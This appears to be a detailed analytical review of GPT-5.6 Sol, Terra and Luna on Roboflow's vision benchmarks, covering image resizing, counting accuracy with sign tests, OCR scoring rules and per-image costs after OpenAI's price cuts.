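Neither company has published how often this happens. It probably doesn't affect Sol's score on Vision Evals much. If many of the pictures there had triggered the problem, high effort should have raised the score, but it stayed at 68.4. Sol also used only about 3,200 tokens per picture on the low-effort detection test, including its answer. By OpenAI's pricing rule, described below, the average picture was therefore no larger than about 1,650 by 1,650 pixels. The problem could be far more common for users who send photographs straight from a phone than it is in the benchmark.

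### What happens to a large image

OpenAI covers each picture with patches of 32 by 32 pixels and bills each patch as 1.2 tokens, according to its guide to image inputs. A picture of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels needs 63 × 63 = 3,969 patches, and a phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 needs 125 × 94 = 11,750.

A setting called *detail* determines whether the software shrinks the picture before the model receives it. For GPT-5.6, "low" fits the picture within 512 by 512 pixels, and "high" fits it within 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and 2,500 patches. "Original" keeps the full size unless a side is longer than 65,535 pixels, and GPT-5.6 follows the same rule if the developer doesn't choose a setting. So by default, Sol receives the phone photograph at full size, which is well into the range where OpenAI says the model is less stable.

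OpenAI rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after resizing. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image, which needs 35,344 patches. OpenAI rejects it at "original" but accepts it at "high", after shrinking it to 2,500 patches.

Earlier models had tighter limits. GPT-5.4 by default shrank images to at most 2,048 pixels on the longer side and 2,500 patches, and GPT-5.5 allowed 6,000 pixels and 10,000 patches. Perhaps OpenAI raised the limits faster than it trained the models to handle larger images. If most of Sol's training images were under about 2,000 pixels, it would have had little training on coordinates beyond that. This would fit the threshold that OpenAI gave Roboflow, but OpenAI's guide doesn't explain the instability or list it among the models' known limitations.

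Sol may produce neat rows because each number it writes depends on both the image and the numbers before it. If the image gives it too little guidance, it may continue the pattern, so that boxes at 100, 200 and 300 are followed by one at 400. Higher effort helps, which suggests that the model does receive the information it needs, since extra reasoning in words couldn't restore detail missing from the input. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require running the same pictures at several sizes.

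### Shrinking or cropping first

Skalski advises resizing or cropping large images before sending them. The simplest way to handle a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is to shrink it by a factor of 2.5, to 1,600 by 1,200. If Sol then returns the box (400, 120, 800, 600), the user multiplies each number by 2.5 to get (1000, 300, 2000, 1500) in the original. The smaller image also costs much less to process because it needs 1,900 patches instead of 11,750.

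Setting detail to "high" would make OpenAI's software shrink the photograph to roughly 1,830 by 1,375 pixels, and the user would have to work out that size before converting the boxes. OpenAI recommends "high" only when a task doesn't need precise coordinates in the original image. For tasks that do, it advises users to resize the image themselves and map the boxes back. A scaled format avoids the need to work out the new size, because a point halfway across the image is still halfway across after resizing.

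Roboflow's tool shrinks pictures until the longest side is at most 2,048 pixels. That should help with a wide 4:3 photograph, which becomes 2,048 by 1,536. A large square picture would still be 2,048 by 2,048, about the size at which OpenAI says problems begin.

Shrinking also removes detail. At a factor of 2.5, a pill 30 pixels across shrinks to 12, less than half the width of a patch. *FindIt* tested whether models could find a particular object, shown in a reference photo, in scenes of roughly 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. GPT-5.4 scored close to zero, although it reached 48 on the same kind of task with frames from robot videos. Given OpenAI's limits for GPT-5.4, the large scenes must have been greatly shrunk, so lost detail is a likely cause, though the scenes may have been harder in other ways.

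To keep the detail, the user could cut the same photograph into six pieces of about 1,333 by 1,500 pixels and send each one separately. If a piece starts 1,333 pixels from the left and 1,500 from the top, the user adds those amounts to the x and y values of every box in it. The six pieces need 11,844 patches in total, so cropping doesn't reduce the number of image tokens. It also cuts some objects in two. Overlapping the pieces solves that but creates duplicate boxes, which are awkward to remove when they have no confidence scores.

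Combining the two methods makes sense for a picture with only a few small targets. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.4 suggests finding the right region, cropping it from the original with a margin, and then asking again about the crop alone. This wouldn't help much with a tray of 50 pills, where the whole picture is the region of interest.

### A test on magazine pages

*RISE Humanities Data Benchmark* (Hindermann, Marti and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Basel, provides some independent evidence. It tests language models on historical documents, using correct answers defined by specialists. On 25 July, nine days after Skalski's post, the Basel team gave Sol 46 pages from twentieth-century magazines and asked it to box every advertisement. Their prompt stated each page's size in pixels.

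Sol did very well at finding advertisements. RISE (2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.949, so the boxes it matched to real advertisements fitted them closely. At the 0.50 threshold, Sol found 119 of the 126 advertisements and drew 27 extra boxes. The reported F1 of 0.947 slightly overstates this result, apparently because it is averaged over pages. Counting all the boxes together gives an F1 of about 0.875.

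This seems at first to contradict the warning about large images. In one of Sol's answers, one box extends to 2,311 pixels across and another to 3,183 pixels down, so the page must be at least that big. A page of that size would need at least 7,300 patches, or 8,760 tokens, but Sol's input for it was only 3,437 tokens, including text. Sol almost certainly received smaller versions of the pages. The "high" setting would produce about that many tokens, with a maximum of 3,000 for the image and a few hundred more for the instructions.

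The Basel run is therefore good evidence for the workaround, but it doesn't test Sol on full-size pages. The run also suggests that users may not always have to convert the boxes themselves. Sol apparently worked from a smaller picture and still gave coordinates for the original page, probably because the prompt included the page's dimensions. Advertisements are easy to box because they are large rectangles with clear borders, and Sol will probably be less precise with pills.

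The 27 extra boxes are harder to interpret. Average precision per page was 0.961, which is possible only if most of the extra boxes fell on a few pages. That would happen if Sol produced a burst of stray boxes like the ones Roboflow saw. It would also happen if Sol boxed small classified advertisements one by one on a page where the specialists had marked them as a single block, which seems the more ordinary explanation.

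## Counting objects

For each counting question, a model gets a picture and a question and has to reply with one whole number. It doesn't have to give coordinates, so it can't lose points by writing them in the wrong format. Skalski wrote that OpenAI's progress was especially visible in detection and counting. The counting scores support this for Sol, though less firmly than the detection scores do, and hardly support it for Terra and Luna.

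### One number, right or wrong

Roboflow's published sample questions include counting the packages of M&M's visible in a machine (the correct answer is 22) and the screws in a plastic bin labelled "DIN 912 M8 x 30" (6). For the second question, the model has to read the label to find the right bin before it can count the screws.

A near miss earns no credit, so a model that answers 21 for the M&M's scores the same as one that answers 3. This makes pictures with many objects much harder than pictures with few. If a model had a 2% chance of overlooking each object, independently of the others, and made no other mistakes, it would count 4 objects correctly 92% of the time (0.98⁴), 22 objects 64% of the time and 50 objects 36% of the time.

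A score of 74% means that 26% of the model's counts were wrong, not that its counts were off by 26%. Most of the wrong answers may be off by only one or two, but Roboflow doesn't publish the average error. Errors that small are acceptable in a rough stock estimate but not in a pharmacist's count.

A correct total can also come from errors that cancel out. If Sol boxed 41 of the 50 pills correctly and drew 9 wrong boxes, as in the rough estimate in the section on detection, counting the boxes would still give the correct total of 50. A model that outputs only a total could make similar offsetting errors without anyone noticing.

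### How large the July lead was

In the July test, Roboflow reported 73.0% for Sol, 67.6% for Terra, 66.2% for Luna and 64.9% for GPT-5.5. The company hasn't published the number of counting questions, but it was probably 74, because the scores match 54, 50, 49 and 48 correct answers out of that total.

A score of 66.2% isn't possible with 37 questions. All four July scores are possible with 148, but the current leaderboard makes that number very unlikely. It has more than a hundred rows, and every score from an individual run is a multiple of 1/74, allowing for rounding. With 148 questions, about half of those scores should fall between multiples of 1/74. There may be slightly fewer than 74 pictures, because Skalski describes asking two separate questions about blister packs, possibly about the same picture.

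Luna beat GPT-5.5 by only one question, and Terra beat it by only two. Skalski's remark that even the cheapest new model outperformed the previous OpenAI baseline rests on Luna's one-question lead.

Sol answered six more of the 74 questions correctly than GPT-5.5. The standard error of Sol's score is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 74), or about 5.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 83%. GPT-5.5's score of 64.9% falls within that range. However, this comparison slightly overstates the uncertainty in Sol's lead, because both models answered the same questions.

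A sign test takes account of this. It ignores every question that both models got right or both got wrong, since those can't separate them, and looks only at the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss. The test asks how often fair coins would give a split at least as lopsided as the real one, in either direction. Roboflow doesn't publish the split, and several are consistent with a lead of six:

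| Questions only Sol got right | Questions only GPT-5.5 got right | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.15 |

Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if Sol correctly answered every question that GPT-5.5 did. That seems unlikely, because GPT-5.5's own total varied by five questions between Roboflow's later runs, so at least some of its answers must change by chance. Roboflow could settle this by publishing which questions each model got right, without releasing the pictures.

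### The re-run

Roboflow later published averages of three runs for all four models. The lowest run, the highest run and the average together determine the middle one, so the table can show all three low-effort runs as numbers of correct answers, in ascending order:

| Model | July | Re-run, low effort | Correct out of 74 in each low-effort run | Re-run, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0% | 74.3% | 54, 55, 56 | 76.1% |
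| GPT-5.5 | 64.9% | 68.0% | 48, 50, 53 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 67.1% | 49, 49, 51 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.6% | 65.8% | 47, 49, 50 | 62.6% |

Sol counted objects better than GPT-5.5 on these 74 questions. Roboflow gives the range of runs for both models at both effort levels, and Sol's worst run (54 correct) beat GPT-5.5's best (53), so luck in a single run can't explain the difference.

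Sol is less certain to keep this lead on other pictures. Its average lead at low effort is 6.3 points, or between four and five questions. If the two models disagree on about 15% of questions, as they would if nine went to one model and three to the other, a test would need roughly 300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a lead that size. This test has 74, so a new set of pictures could easily double the lead or erase it. Sol's lead of about 25 points in detection is much larger.

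At low effort, Terra and Luna no longer beat GPT-5.5. The three are best treated as tied, because the differences between them are small compared with the variation between runs. More surprisingly, Terra's three high-effort runs scored between 59.5% and 64.9%, all below GPT-5.5's worst high-effort run of 66.2% (Roboflow, 2026). Luna did better than Terra at both effort levels, as it did at the stricter detection thresholds. But Roboflow reports a spread of nearly seven points between Luna's high-effort runs, so Luna's score of 70.7% is a rather imprecise estimate.

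Skalski's statement that counting improved across the whole GPT-5.6 family is true of the July scores but not of the later ones. The AI judge didn't cause the change, because all four models score the same by strict match.

The re-run is also probably not independent of the July test. Each of the four models' July scores reappears as the lowest or highest of its three low-effort runs, so Roboflow probably kept the July run and added two new ones. If so, the new runs alone average 55.5 correct answers for Sol, 51.5 for GPT-5.5, 50 for Luna and 48 for Terra. Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 would shrink from six questions to four, and Terra and Luna would fall further behind.

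If Roboflow did keep the old runs, it probably hasn't changed the counting test since July. GPT-5.5's counting score is unchanged in the 6 August snapshot, which is consistent with this. The July counting scores would then be far more trustworthy than the July detection scores.

In the August snapshot, Roboflow (2026) ranked GPT-5.5 12th of 25 models in counting, with a score slightly above the median of 63.5%, but 19th in detection. Skalski described GPT-5.5 as far behind the strongest models in both tasks. That may be true of counting, but GPT-5.5 was still about average at it, so Sol had less catching up to do there than in detection.

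### What Sol got right and wrong

In one of Skalski's two examples of success, Sol correctly counted heavily overlapping metal brackets. Part of each bracket is hidden and the edges of neighbouring brackets run into each other, which makes it hard to tell whether two visible pieces belong to the same bracket.

In the other, Sol counted only the bullet holes inside certain scoring zones. Skalski takes this as a sign that it understood both what to count and where. That is the natural reading, but the total alone is weak evidence for it, because a model that missed one hole inside a zone and included one outside would also have given the right number. Asking for a box around each counted hole would reveal such a mistake.

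One success on a hard picture is also weak evidence of how well a model counts in general. Roboflow's *Qwen3.8-Max for Vision* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max counted 10 flat metal brackets in a blue bin when the correct answer was 12. This may well be the picture that Sol got right. Despite this error, Qwen3.8-Max was tied for first place in counting at the time.

Blister packs were much harder for Sol. Roboflow asked it to count the empty slots and, in a separate prompt, the pills still sealed in the package. Skalski blames the repeated layout, the reflections and the small visual difference between a full slot and an empty one. The repetition probably makes it hard to keep track of which slots have been counted. A model might also calculate the total from the grid's rows and columns without checking each slot.

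Asking for counts of both sealed pills and empty slots gives the user an easy check, because the two must add up to the total number of slots. If a pack has 30 slots and the model reports 22 sealed pills and 9 empty slots, at least one answer is wrong. The check misses errors that cancel out, such as 23 and 7 when the true numbers are 22 and 8.

Roboflow asked Sol to count the abnormal or defective candies in a picture where some were larger than others. The model was meant to compare the candies' sizes and count only the unusually large ones. Sol gave the wrong number, and Skalski couldn't tell whether it had miscounted or misunderstood which candies to count.

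The score doesn't distinguish between two plausible explanations. Sol may have tried to count the large candies and missed one, which would be a vision error. Or it may have reasonably interpreted "defective" as chipped or discoloured and counted those candies correctly.

Asking Sol how many candies are larger than the rest could show whether the error came from the original wording or from Sol's vision. If Sol answers correctly, the wording was probably the problem, but if it still gets the number wrong, its vision is the more likely cause. Having it draw boxes around the candies it considers abnormal would be even more informative. Roboflow doesn't report either test.

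Several of the published questions similarly depend on how a model interprets a category, such as "intact" capsules or workers "standing or kneeling directly on" a steel grid. Counting scores therefore partly measure whether a model reads a phrase the same way as the person who wrote the answer key. This doesn't make the questions unfair, since users write ambiguous requests too. Ambiguity also can't explain most of Sol's mistakes, because the best models now get more than 90% of the same questions right.

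### Whether to use a VLM for counting at all

Ordinary image-processing software has been able to count pills for decades, so a flagship language model is an odd choice for the task. One simple method is template matching, available in the free library OpenCV. The programmer cuts out a small picture of one pill. The program slides it across the photograph, calculates how closely the two match at every position, and counts the places where the match is above a set threshold and better than at neighbouring positions.

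With a fixed camera, steady lighting and pills that don't overlap, a dedicated counting program takes a fraction of a second on a cheap computer and gives the same answer every time. Sol takes about six seconds to answer a counting question and gets roughly one in four wrong. That rate covers a mix of counting questions, so Sol's error rate for pills may differ. Still, no pharmacy could accept an error rate close to that, and a robot on a packing line couldn't wait six seconds for each tray.

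Blister packs show the contrast especially well, because their repeated layout gives Sol trouble but helps a conventional program. Once a programmer has specified where the slots are, the program only has to check each one for a pill, so it can't skip a slot or count one twice. Better lighting can remove many of the reflections. The objection to VLMs is correct for a job like this, which a company does thousands of times a day under the same conditions.

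However, template matching fails quickly when conditions vary. If the camera moves closer, the pills no longer match the template in size. Tilted, shiny or partly hidden objects cause similar problems. A trained detector handles much more variation, but it needs labelled pictures.

A VLM needs no such preparation. The same model can count screws in a bin that it has to identify from a printed label, bullet holes inside a scoring zone, and workers on a building site. Writing a separate program for each of these would take far longer than typing the question, and a program wouldn't be worth writing for a question someone asks only once. A user can also ask a language model to write the OpenCV program that counts the pills, but Roboflow's counting scores don't measure how well that works.

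The other defence of VLMs is that they can prepare the training data for a smaller, faster model. Roboflow sells a tool for this called Auto Label. The user names the objects, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash draws boxes around them in every picture (Roboflow, *Auto-Label Image Data for Computer Vision Models*, 2026). The user then trains a detector on those boxes, so the VLM's slowness matters only while the data is being prepared.

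People still have to review the boxes and correct missing or loose ones. Gemini returns every box at full confidence, so reviewers can't start with the doubtful ones. It also uses only the object's name, not the description field, which would be a problem for a category like "abnormal candy". A detector trained on uncorrected labels could learn the VLM's mistakes.

Roboflow now offers OpenAI models for this work, but apparently not the GPT-5.6 family. On 8 September 2026, less than two months after Skalski's post, Roboflow (2026) presented OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra as Auto Label's default model. Roboflow's current manual lists three later OpenAI models among the choices, but not Sol, Terra or Luna.

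A counting score is only indirect evidence of how well a model can label data. Training a detector on boxes requires the location of each pill, which a count of 22 doesn't provide. Counting could still help with the review. If a model draws 19 boxes on a picture but separately counts 22 objects, a person should look at that picture first.

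## Reading text and extracting data

In the July test, Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 at transcribing text and about five points lower at extracting a requested piece of information. Both results count against the title of Skalski's post.

### Similarity and exact match

A person reading a full transcription can usually understand it despite a few wrong letters, so partial credit makes sense. But an extracted item, such as a serial number, often goes straight into a database, where an almost correct answer is usually useless and can be worse than no answer because it looks plausible.

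Character similarity is a way of giving partial credit. The common method counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the model's answer into the correct one. It divides that number by the length of the text and subtracts the result from 1. (Roboflow doesn't give its exact formula.)

One of Roboflow's sample questions asks for a licence plate number, and the correct answer is KA52B3713. If a model returns KA52B3718, eight of the nine characters are right, so the answer scores 89% on similarity but zero on exact match. Exact match is the better rule here because a parking fine for KA52B3718 would go to the wrong driver.

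This kind of error barely lowers the similarity score of a long page. One wrong digit among 2,000 characters still leaves a score of 99.95%. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *ParseBench-2* and add that similarity scores can also penalise harmless differences. In their example, writing 1,250 as 1,350 deserves a substantial penalty and writing it as 1250 deserves none, but character similarity counts each as one edit in five characters and gives both 80%. Their benchmark deducts at least ten points out of 100 for a critical error, however long the page is.

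Exact match can be too strict. "KA 52 B 3713" is a correct reading, but the spaces would make it fail. Roboflow therefore instructs the model to leave out spaces and keep letters, digits, leading zeros and hyphens, though a correct reading that doesn't follow this format still scores zero.

### The July scores

Roboflow scored transcription by mean similarity. Skalski didn't say how the company scored extraction, but the four scores fit a test of 97 questions, each marked right or wrong. No other number of questions below 167 fits all four.

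| Model | Transcription, mean similarity | Extraction | Extraction answers right, if out of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.2% | 87.6% | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7% | 82.5% | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.8% | 79.4% | 77 |

GPT-5.5 leads Sol by half a point in transcription. Differences in how the two models use commas or line breaks could explain the gap, so they are best treated as tied.

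The extraction gap is larger, but five questions is still weak evidence. The sign test from the section on counting gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06 even if GPT-5.5 got five questions right that Sol missed and Sol got none right that GPT-5.5 missed. Any other split with the same gap gives a higher p-value. The July scores therefore don't establish that Sol is worse at extraction in general. Terra's deficit of eight questions is harder to attribute to chance.

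These results don't show that Sol is better, though, and the title's claim depends on that or on a reason to give text less weight. Skalski acknowledged the larger gap in extraction but still called Sol clearly the best vision model OpenAI had released. That is defensible if detection matters most to the reader. But a company that wanted invoice numbers from scanned pages would have had no reason in July to switch from GPT-5.5 for better accuracy.

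OpenAI also had less room to improve on GPT-5.5 in reading than in detection. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 88.9% for document understanding and 30% for counting on the older 67-prompt benchmark (Roboflow, 2026). In the August snapshot, Roboflow ranked it tenth of 25 models in both transcription and extraction. The median scores were 89.3% for transcription and 86.6% for extraction, so Sol's July results would have put it slightly above the median in transcription and about four questions below the median in extraction.

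### What Sol could and couldn't read

Sol transcribed one handwritten note in full and extracted a requested date from another. It also read the size printed around the curved sidewall of a dirty, worn tyre and returned the live score from a hockey broadcast in the format Roboflow had asked for.

It failed to read the expiry date on a blister pack correctly. The text was small, vertical and low in contrast, with reflections across it, and Skalski suggests these conditions may explain the error. They probably do, but one picture isn't enough to tell which of them mattered. Roboflow doesn't report cropping the date, turning it upright and asking again, which would test at least the effects of size and orientation.

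How predictable the text is may matter as much as how clear it is. Tyre sizes follow a standard pattern with a limited set of common values, so a model that can read most of the characters has a good chance of guessing the rest. In handwritten sentences, the surrounding words help narrow down an illegible one. An expiry date is much harder to guess, since almost any month and several years are plausible. The hockey score is equally hard to guess, but broadcasters display it in large type.

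These examples don't show how often Sol succeeds, but they do suggest that dirt and curvature aren't enough to defeat it.

### The rebuilt OCR task

Roboflow replaced the separate transcription and extraction tests with one broader OCR task at some point between 6 August, when its snapshot still listed both, and 8 October, the date of the scores in Roboflow's *GPT-5.6 Luna vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The new task has four categories, and each has its own scoring rule:

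| Category | A sample question, paraphrased | How the answer scores | Estimated share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | Read the number on an animal's ear tag | All or nothing, by exact match | 38% |
| Transcription | Transcribe an Italian birth record in reading order | Character similarity | 8% |
| Structured JSON | Return eight fields from an appliance label | By how many fields match, with missing and extra fields counting against the model | 39% |
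| Text localization | Box and transcribe every marking on a circuit board | A marking counts only if its box overlaps the true one by more than half and its text matches exactly | 15% |

The shares are estimates, because Roboflow publishes only the category scores and the overall mean. The estimated shares reproduce the overall scores of about a dozen models almost exactly. The single-value scores also move in steps that suggest there are 230 single-value questions. That would make about 600 questions in total, with only about 50 transcriptions.

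The JSON rule is less strict than exact match but stricter than similarity. If a model gets one digit of the appliance's serial number wrong and everything else right, it has seven of eight fields correct, or 87.5% by a simple count, even though the wrong serial number could make the whole record useless. Some of the other fields, such as the brand (Electrolux) and the voltage (220 V), are easy. Doulcet and colleagues also object to this kind of scoring, because a trivial mistake can lower the score as much as a wrong number.

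Text localization is the most demanding category because the model has to both read each marking and place a box around it correctly. One sample picture is a poster with two words, "FLOWER" and "POWER", and another is a circuit diagram with 27 labels. A model that reads all 27 labels correctly but places the boxes badly gets no credit for its reading.

At low effort, the four models scored as follows on the rebuilt task:

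| Model | Single value | Transcription | Structured JSON | Text localization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 91.7% | 82.0% | 52.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.2% | 88.0% | 80.7% | 26.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.1% | 79.9% | 76.8% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.6% | 75.5% | 73.6% | 39.7% | 51.8% |

All of these scores come from one preliminary run per model. Roboflow (2026) listed the same figures for Sol on 19 November as on 8 October.

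Sol's OCR score of 63.6% is much lower than the 90.7% in Skalski's July post because the test changed, so the drop doesn't show that the model became worse at reading. The same is true of GPT-5.5's drop from 91.2% to 58.4%. The July figure was an average similarity for transcriptions alone, while transcription now makes up only about a twelfth of the OCR score. Nearly two fifths of the questions give no credit for a near miss, and others require bounding boxes.

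Sol's 91.7% for transcription is the closest match to its 90.7% in July, but the two scores are only roughly comparable. GPT-5.5 fell by about three points between the two measures while Sol rose by one, which suggests that the pictures or the scoring also changed. The July extraction measure has no direct successor, because its questions now fall under single values or structured JSON. The single-value questions must be far harder than the July ones, since GPT-5.5 got 87.6% of the July questions right but only 42.2% of the single-value questions.

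### Whether Sol still trails GPT-5.5

Sol no longer trails GPT-5.5 on the rebuilt task. It leads by 5.2 points overall and scores higher in all four categories. Roboflow's comparison of the two models shows the same pattern at high effort.

About three quarters of Sol's overall lead comes from text localization, where it scores nearly twice as high as GPT-5.5. Without that category, its lead shrinks to roughly a point and a half. In the single values category, Sol got 100 of the 230 questions right and GPT-5.5 got 97. The standard error of either score is about 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of three questions is very weak evidence that Sol is better.

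Sol's 3.7-point lead in transcription looks more substantial, but the test has only about 50 questions, so two blank or badly truncated answers from GPT-5.5 would be enough to produce it. Repeated runs would help, and Roboflow says it may do them later.

Sol leads GPT-5.5 by about 26 points in text localization, close to its lead of about 25 points in detection. Roboflow's text localization prompts put x first, the order that works best with GPT-5.6, whereas its detection samples put y first. (The part of the prompt that Roboflow prints doesn't give the scale.) Sol leads in both tasks, so its advantage is unlikely to depend on one coordinate order. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol seems to be mainly in locating things, including text, and much less in reading text.

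Terra and Luna trail GPT-5.5 overall, although they clearly beat it at localization. Luna got 68 single values right, 29 fewer than GPT-5.5. That difference is statistically significant by the sign test, regardless of how much the two models' correct answers overlap. For plain reading, choosing a cheaper GPT-5.6 model over GPT-5.5 therefore reduced accuracy, at least with Luna.

### Why 91.7 and 43.5 can belong to the same model

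Sol scored 91.7% on transcription but only 43.5% on single values. Part of the gap arises because one wrong character makes a whole value wrong. If a model read each character correctly 91.7% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all nine characters of a licence plate right only 0.917⁹ of the time, or 46%. That is close to Sol's 43.5%, but it isn't the whole explanation.

The close match is a coincidence. For Terra, which scored 79.9% on transcription, the same calculation predicts 13% of single values right, but Terra got 36.1%. Real errors aren't spread evenly across characters. A model that skips a paragraph loses many characters at once, which lowers its similarity score a lot without making it worse at reading a plate. The calculation still shows why a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a high exact-match score.

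Transcriptions also usually consist of words, so a language model can work out a blurred word from the rest of the sentence. It can't do that with a blurred digit on an ear tag that reads 7072872, because every digit is as likely as any other.

Some single-value questions also require more than reading characters. On an electricity meter with five dials, neighbouring dials normally turn in opposite directions, and a pointer between two numbers usually means the lower one. A model can therefore recognise every printed digit and still report the wrong value. For the licence-plate question, the model has to find the largest plate in view before reading it.

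Roboflow evidently chose difficult pictures, though the best models now get more than 80% of these questions right. A user with clean scans, such as clearly printed invoices, should expect better results from Sol than its 43.5% score implies. The 91.7% figure can be too optimistic, because a transcription that looks nearly perfect may still have a wrong digit in the one number that matters.

### Other tests of GPT-5.6's reading

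There is little independent evidence about how well the GPT-5.6 models read ordinary text. On the day of their release, LlamaIndex, the company behind *ParseBench-2*, tested them on an earlier version of that benchmark. It reported on X that they read text and tables very well but struggled with charts and layout. The result for text is consistent with Sol's high transcription scores.

LlamaIndex's finding on layout seems to contradict Skalski, who considered layout one of GPT-5.6's clearest strengths. The two companies used different tests, and LlamaIndex's short announcement gives no layout scores, so it isn't clear how serious the disagreement is. LlamaIndex also found Luna only slightly weaker than Sol. This agrees with Roboflow's July results, in which Luna was one extraction question behind. On the rebuilt task, Luna is nearly 12 points behind, probably because harder questions separate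 the models more.

*Learning to Read Braille* (2026) tested Sol on pictures of Braille. At high effort, Sol correctly read 27.3% of one-word texts in Grade 1 Braille, which spells words out letter by letter, and only 6.0% of longer ones. It answered "hello world" for eight unrelated pictures. Braille is very different from anything Roboflow tested, and these percentages don't measure Sol's accuracy on print. But Sol returned a common phrase when it couldn't read the dots, and if it does the same with a smudged label, the user will get a plausible answer with no sign that anything went wrong.

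*TextVerifier* (2026) tested whether models notice badly rendered Chinese text in images, and Sol almost never flagged an error. The paper presents a small specialised model as the better tool for this, which is an incentive to stress the weaknesses of general ones. Sol may read malformed characters as the intended ones. That often helps in everyday transcription, but it makes Sol a doubtful choice for proofreading packaging or signs.

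Given these results, asking Sol whether it read a value correctly may not catch many mistakes. Some values can be checked without a model. Roboflow's sample picture of a shipping container shows the number BMOU5848980, whose last digit is a check digit calculated from the ten characters before it. If a model misreads one of the other digits, the calculation almost always gives a different result, and the software can send the picture to a person. Expiry dates don't normally have a check digit, so for the blister pack a program could do little more than reject impossible dates.

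## Tokens, speed and cost per image

In July, Sol cost more per image than any other model in Roboflow's test except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI has since cut its prices, and by November Sol cost less per image than GPT-5.5.

### What makes up the cost of an image

Providers charge one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens. Roboflow's *vision token counts* (2026) gives the formula:

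cost = (image tokens + text tokens) × input price + output tokens × output price

The picture usually makes up most of the input, and the output includes any reasoning as well as the answer.

For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, OpenAI's calculator gives 1,229 tokens, which cost 0.49 cents at Sol's November price of $4 per million. An instruction of 100 tokens adds 0.04 cents, and an answer of 500 tokens, at $20 per million, adds 1 cent. The total is about 1.5 cents. The answer makes up two thirds of that cost but just over a quarter of the tokens. If the user asked for a one-word answer with no reasoning, the same picture would cost about half a cent.

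The GPT-5.5 calculator in Roboflow's post counts patches but leaves out the 1.2 multiplier that OpenAI now lists for that model, so it underestimates image tokens by about a sixth. This doesn't affect the benchmark, because Roboflow takes its token counts from each provider's usage reports.

### The July test

Roboflow published rounded averages in July. The last column multiplies them by 100,000:

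| Model | Cost per image | Time per image | Cost of 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 2.5 cents | about 10 seconds | $2,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | about 1 cent | about 6 seconds | $1,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | under 0.5 cents | just over 5 seconds | under $500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.8 cents | close to Luna's | $800 |

The cost difference between Sol and Luna was about a dollar for 50 pictures and more than $2,000 for 100,000. Luna was cheaper than Gemini, so Skalski's preference for Gemini in bulk work depended on its accuracy as well as its price.

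At 10 seconds per image, Sol would take more than eleven days to process 100,000 images one at a time, but a developer can send many requests at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model's reference page, lists a limit of 500,000 tokens per minute for customers on the lowest paid tier. Sol averaged about 2,400 tokens per image in November, so that limit allows roughly 200 images a minute, or all 100,000 in about eight hours. Time per image matters more when a person or machine is waiting for each answer.

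### Three price cuts

OpenAI changed the price of every GPT-5.6 model within seven weeks of their release. The table gives dollars per million tokens, with input before output:

| Model | Launch, 9 July | From 30 July | From 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $2 / $12 |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

The launch prices come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributed the July price cuts to more efficient models and servers. However, the recent gains it quantified were a 20% lower serving cost and a rise of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency, which are far too small to explain Luna's 80% price cut by themselves. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to competition, including from cheaper Chinese models with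 downloadable weights. Efficiency and competition probably both contributed.

Sol's price cut is a promotion. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said it would run until at least 21 November. It seems to have continued past that date, because Roboflow's cost for Sol on the reasoning task still matched the lower price after Roboflow updated its prices on 29 November.

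### What changed by November

Roboflow multiplies the tokens it measured by each model's latest list price, so a price cut lowers the costs on its leaderboard even if nobody runs the model again. On 10 November, Roboflow listed these averages across the five tasks at low effort. The last column estimates what the same tokens would have cost at launch prices:

| Model | Cost per image | Time per image | Cost at launch prices |
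|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 cents | 12.2 seconds | about 2.7 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.0 cents | 9.5 seconds | about 1.3 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.11 cents | 8.6 seconds | about 0.55 cents |

Estimating Sol's cost at the old prices requires splitting its tokens into input and output, because OpenAI cut the output price by more than the input price. Sol used about 2,400 tokens per image. A cost of 1.9 cents at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens implies roughly 1,800 input and 600 output tokens. At the old prices of $5 and $30, the same tokens would cost 2.7 cents (0.9 for input and 1.8 for output).

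All three estimates are slightly higher than the July costs, though the July figures are too rounded to show exactly how much higher. The drop in Sol's and Luna's costs therefore came entirely from the price cuts. Terra's price cut roughly offset the increase in the cost of the tasks themselves. At November's averages, 100,000 images would cost about $1,900 with Sol, $1,000 with Terra and $110 with Luna.

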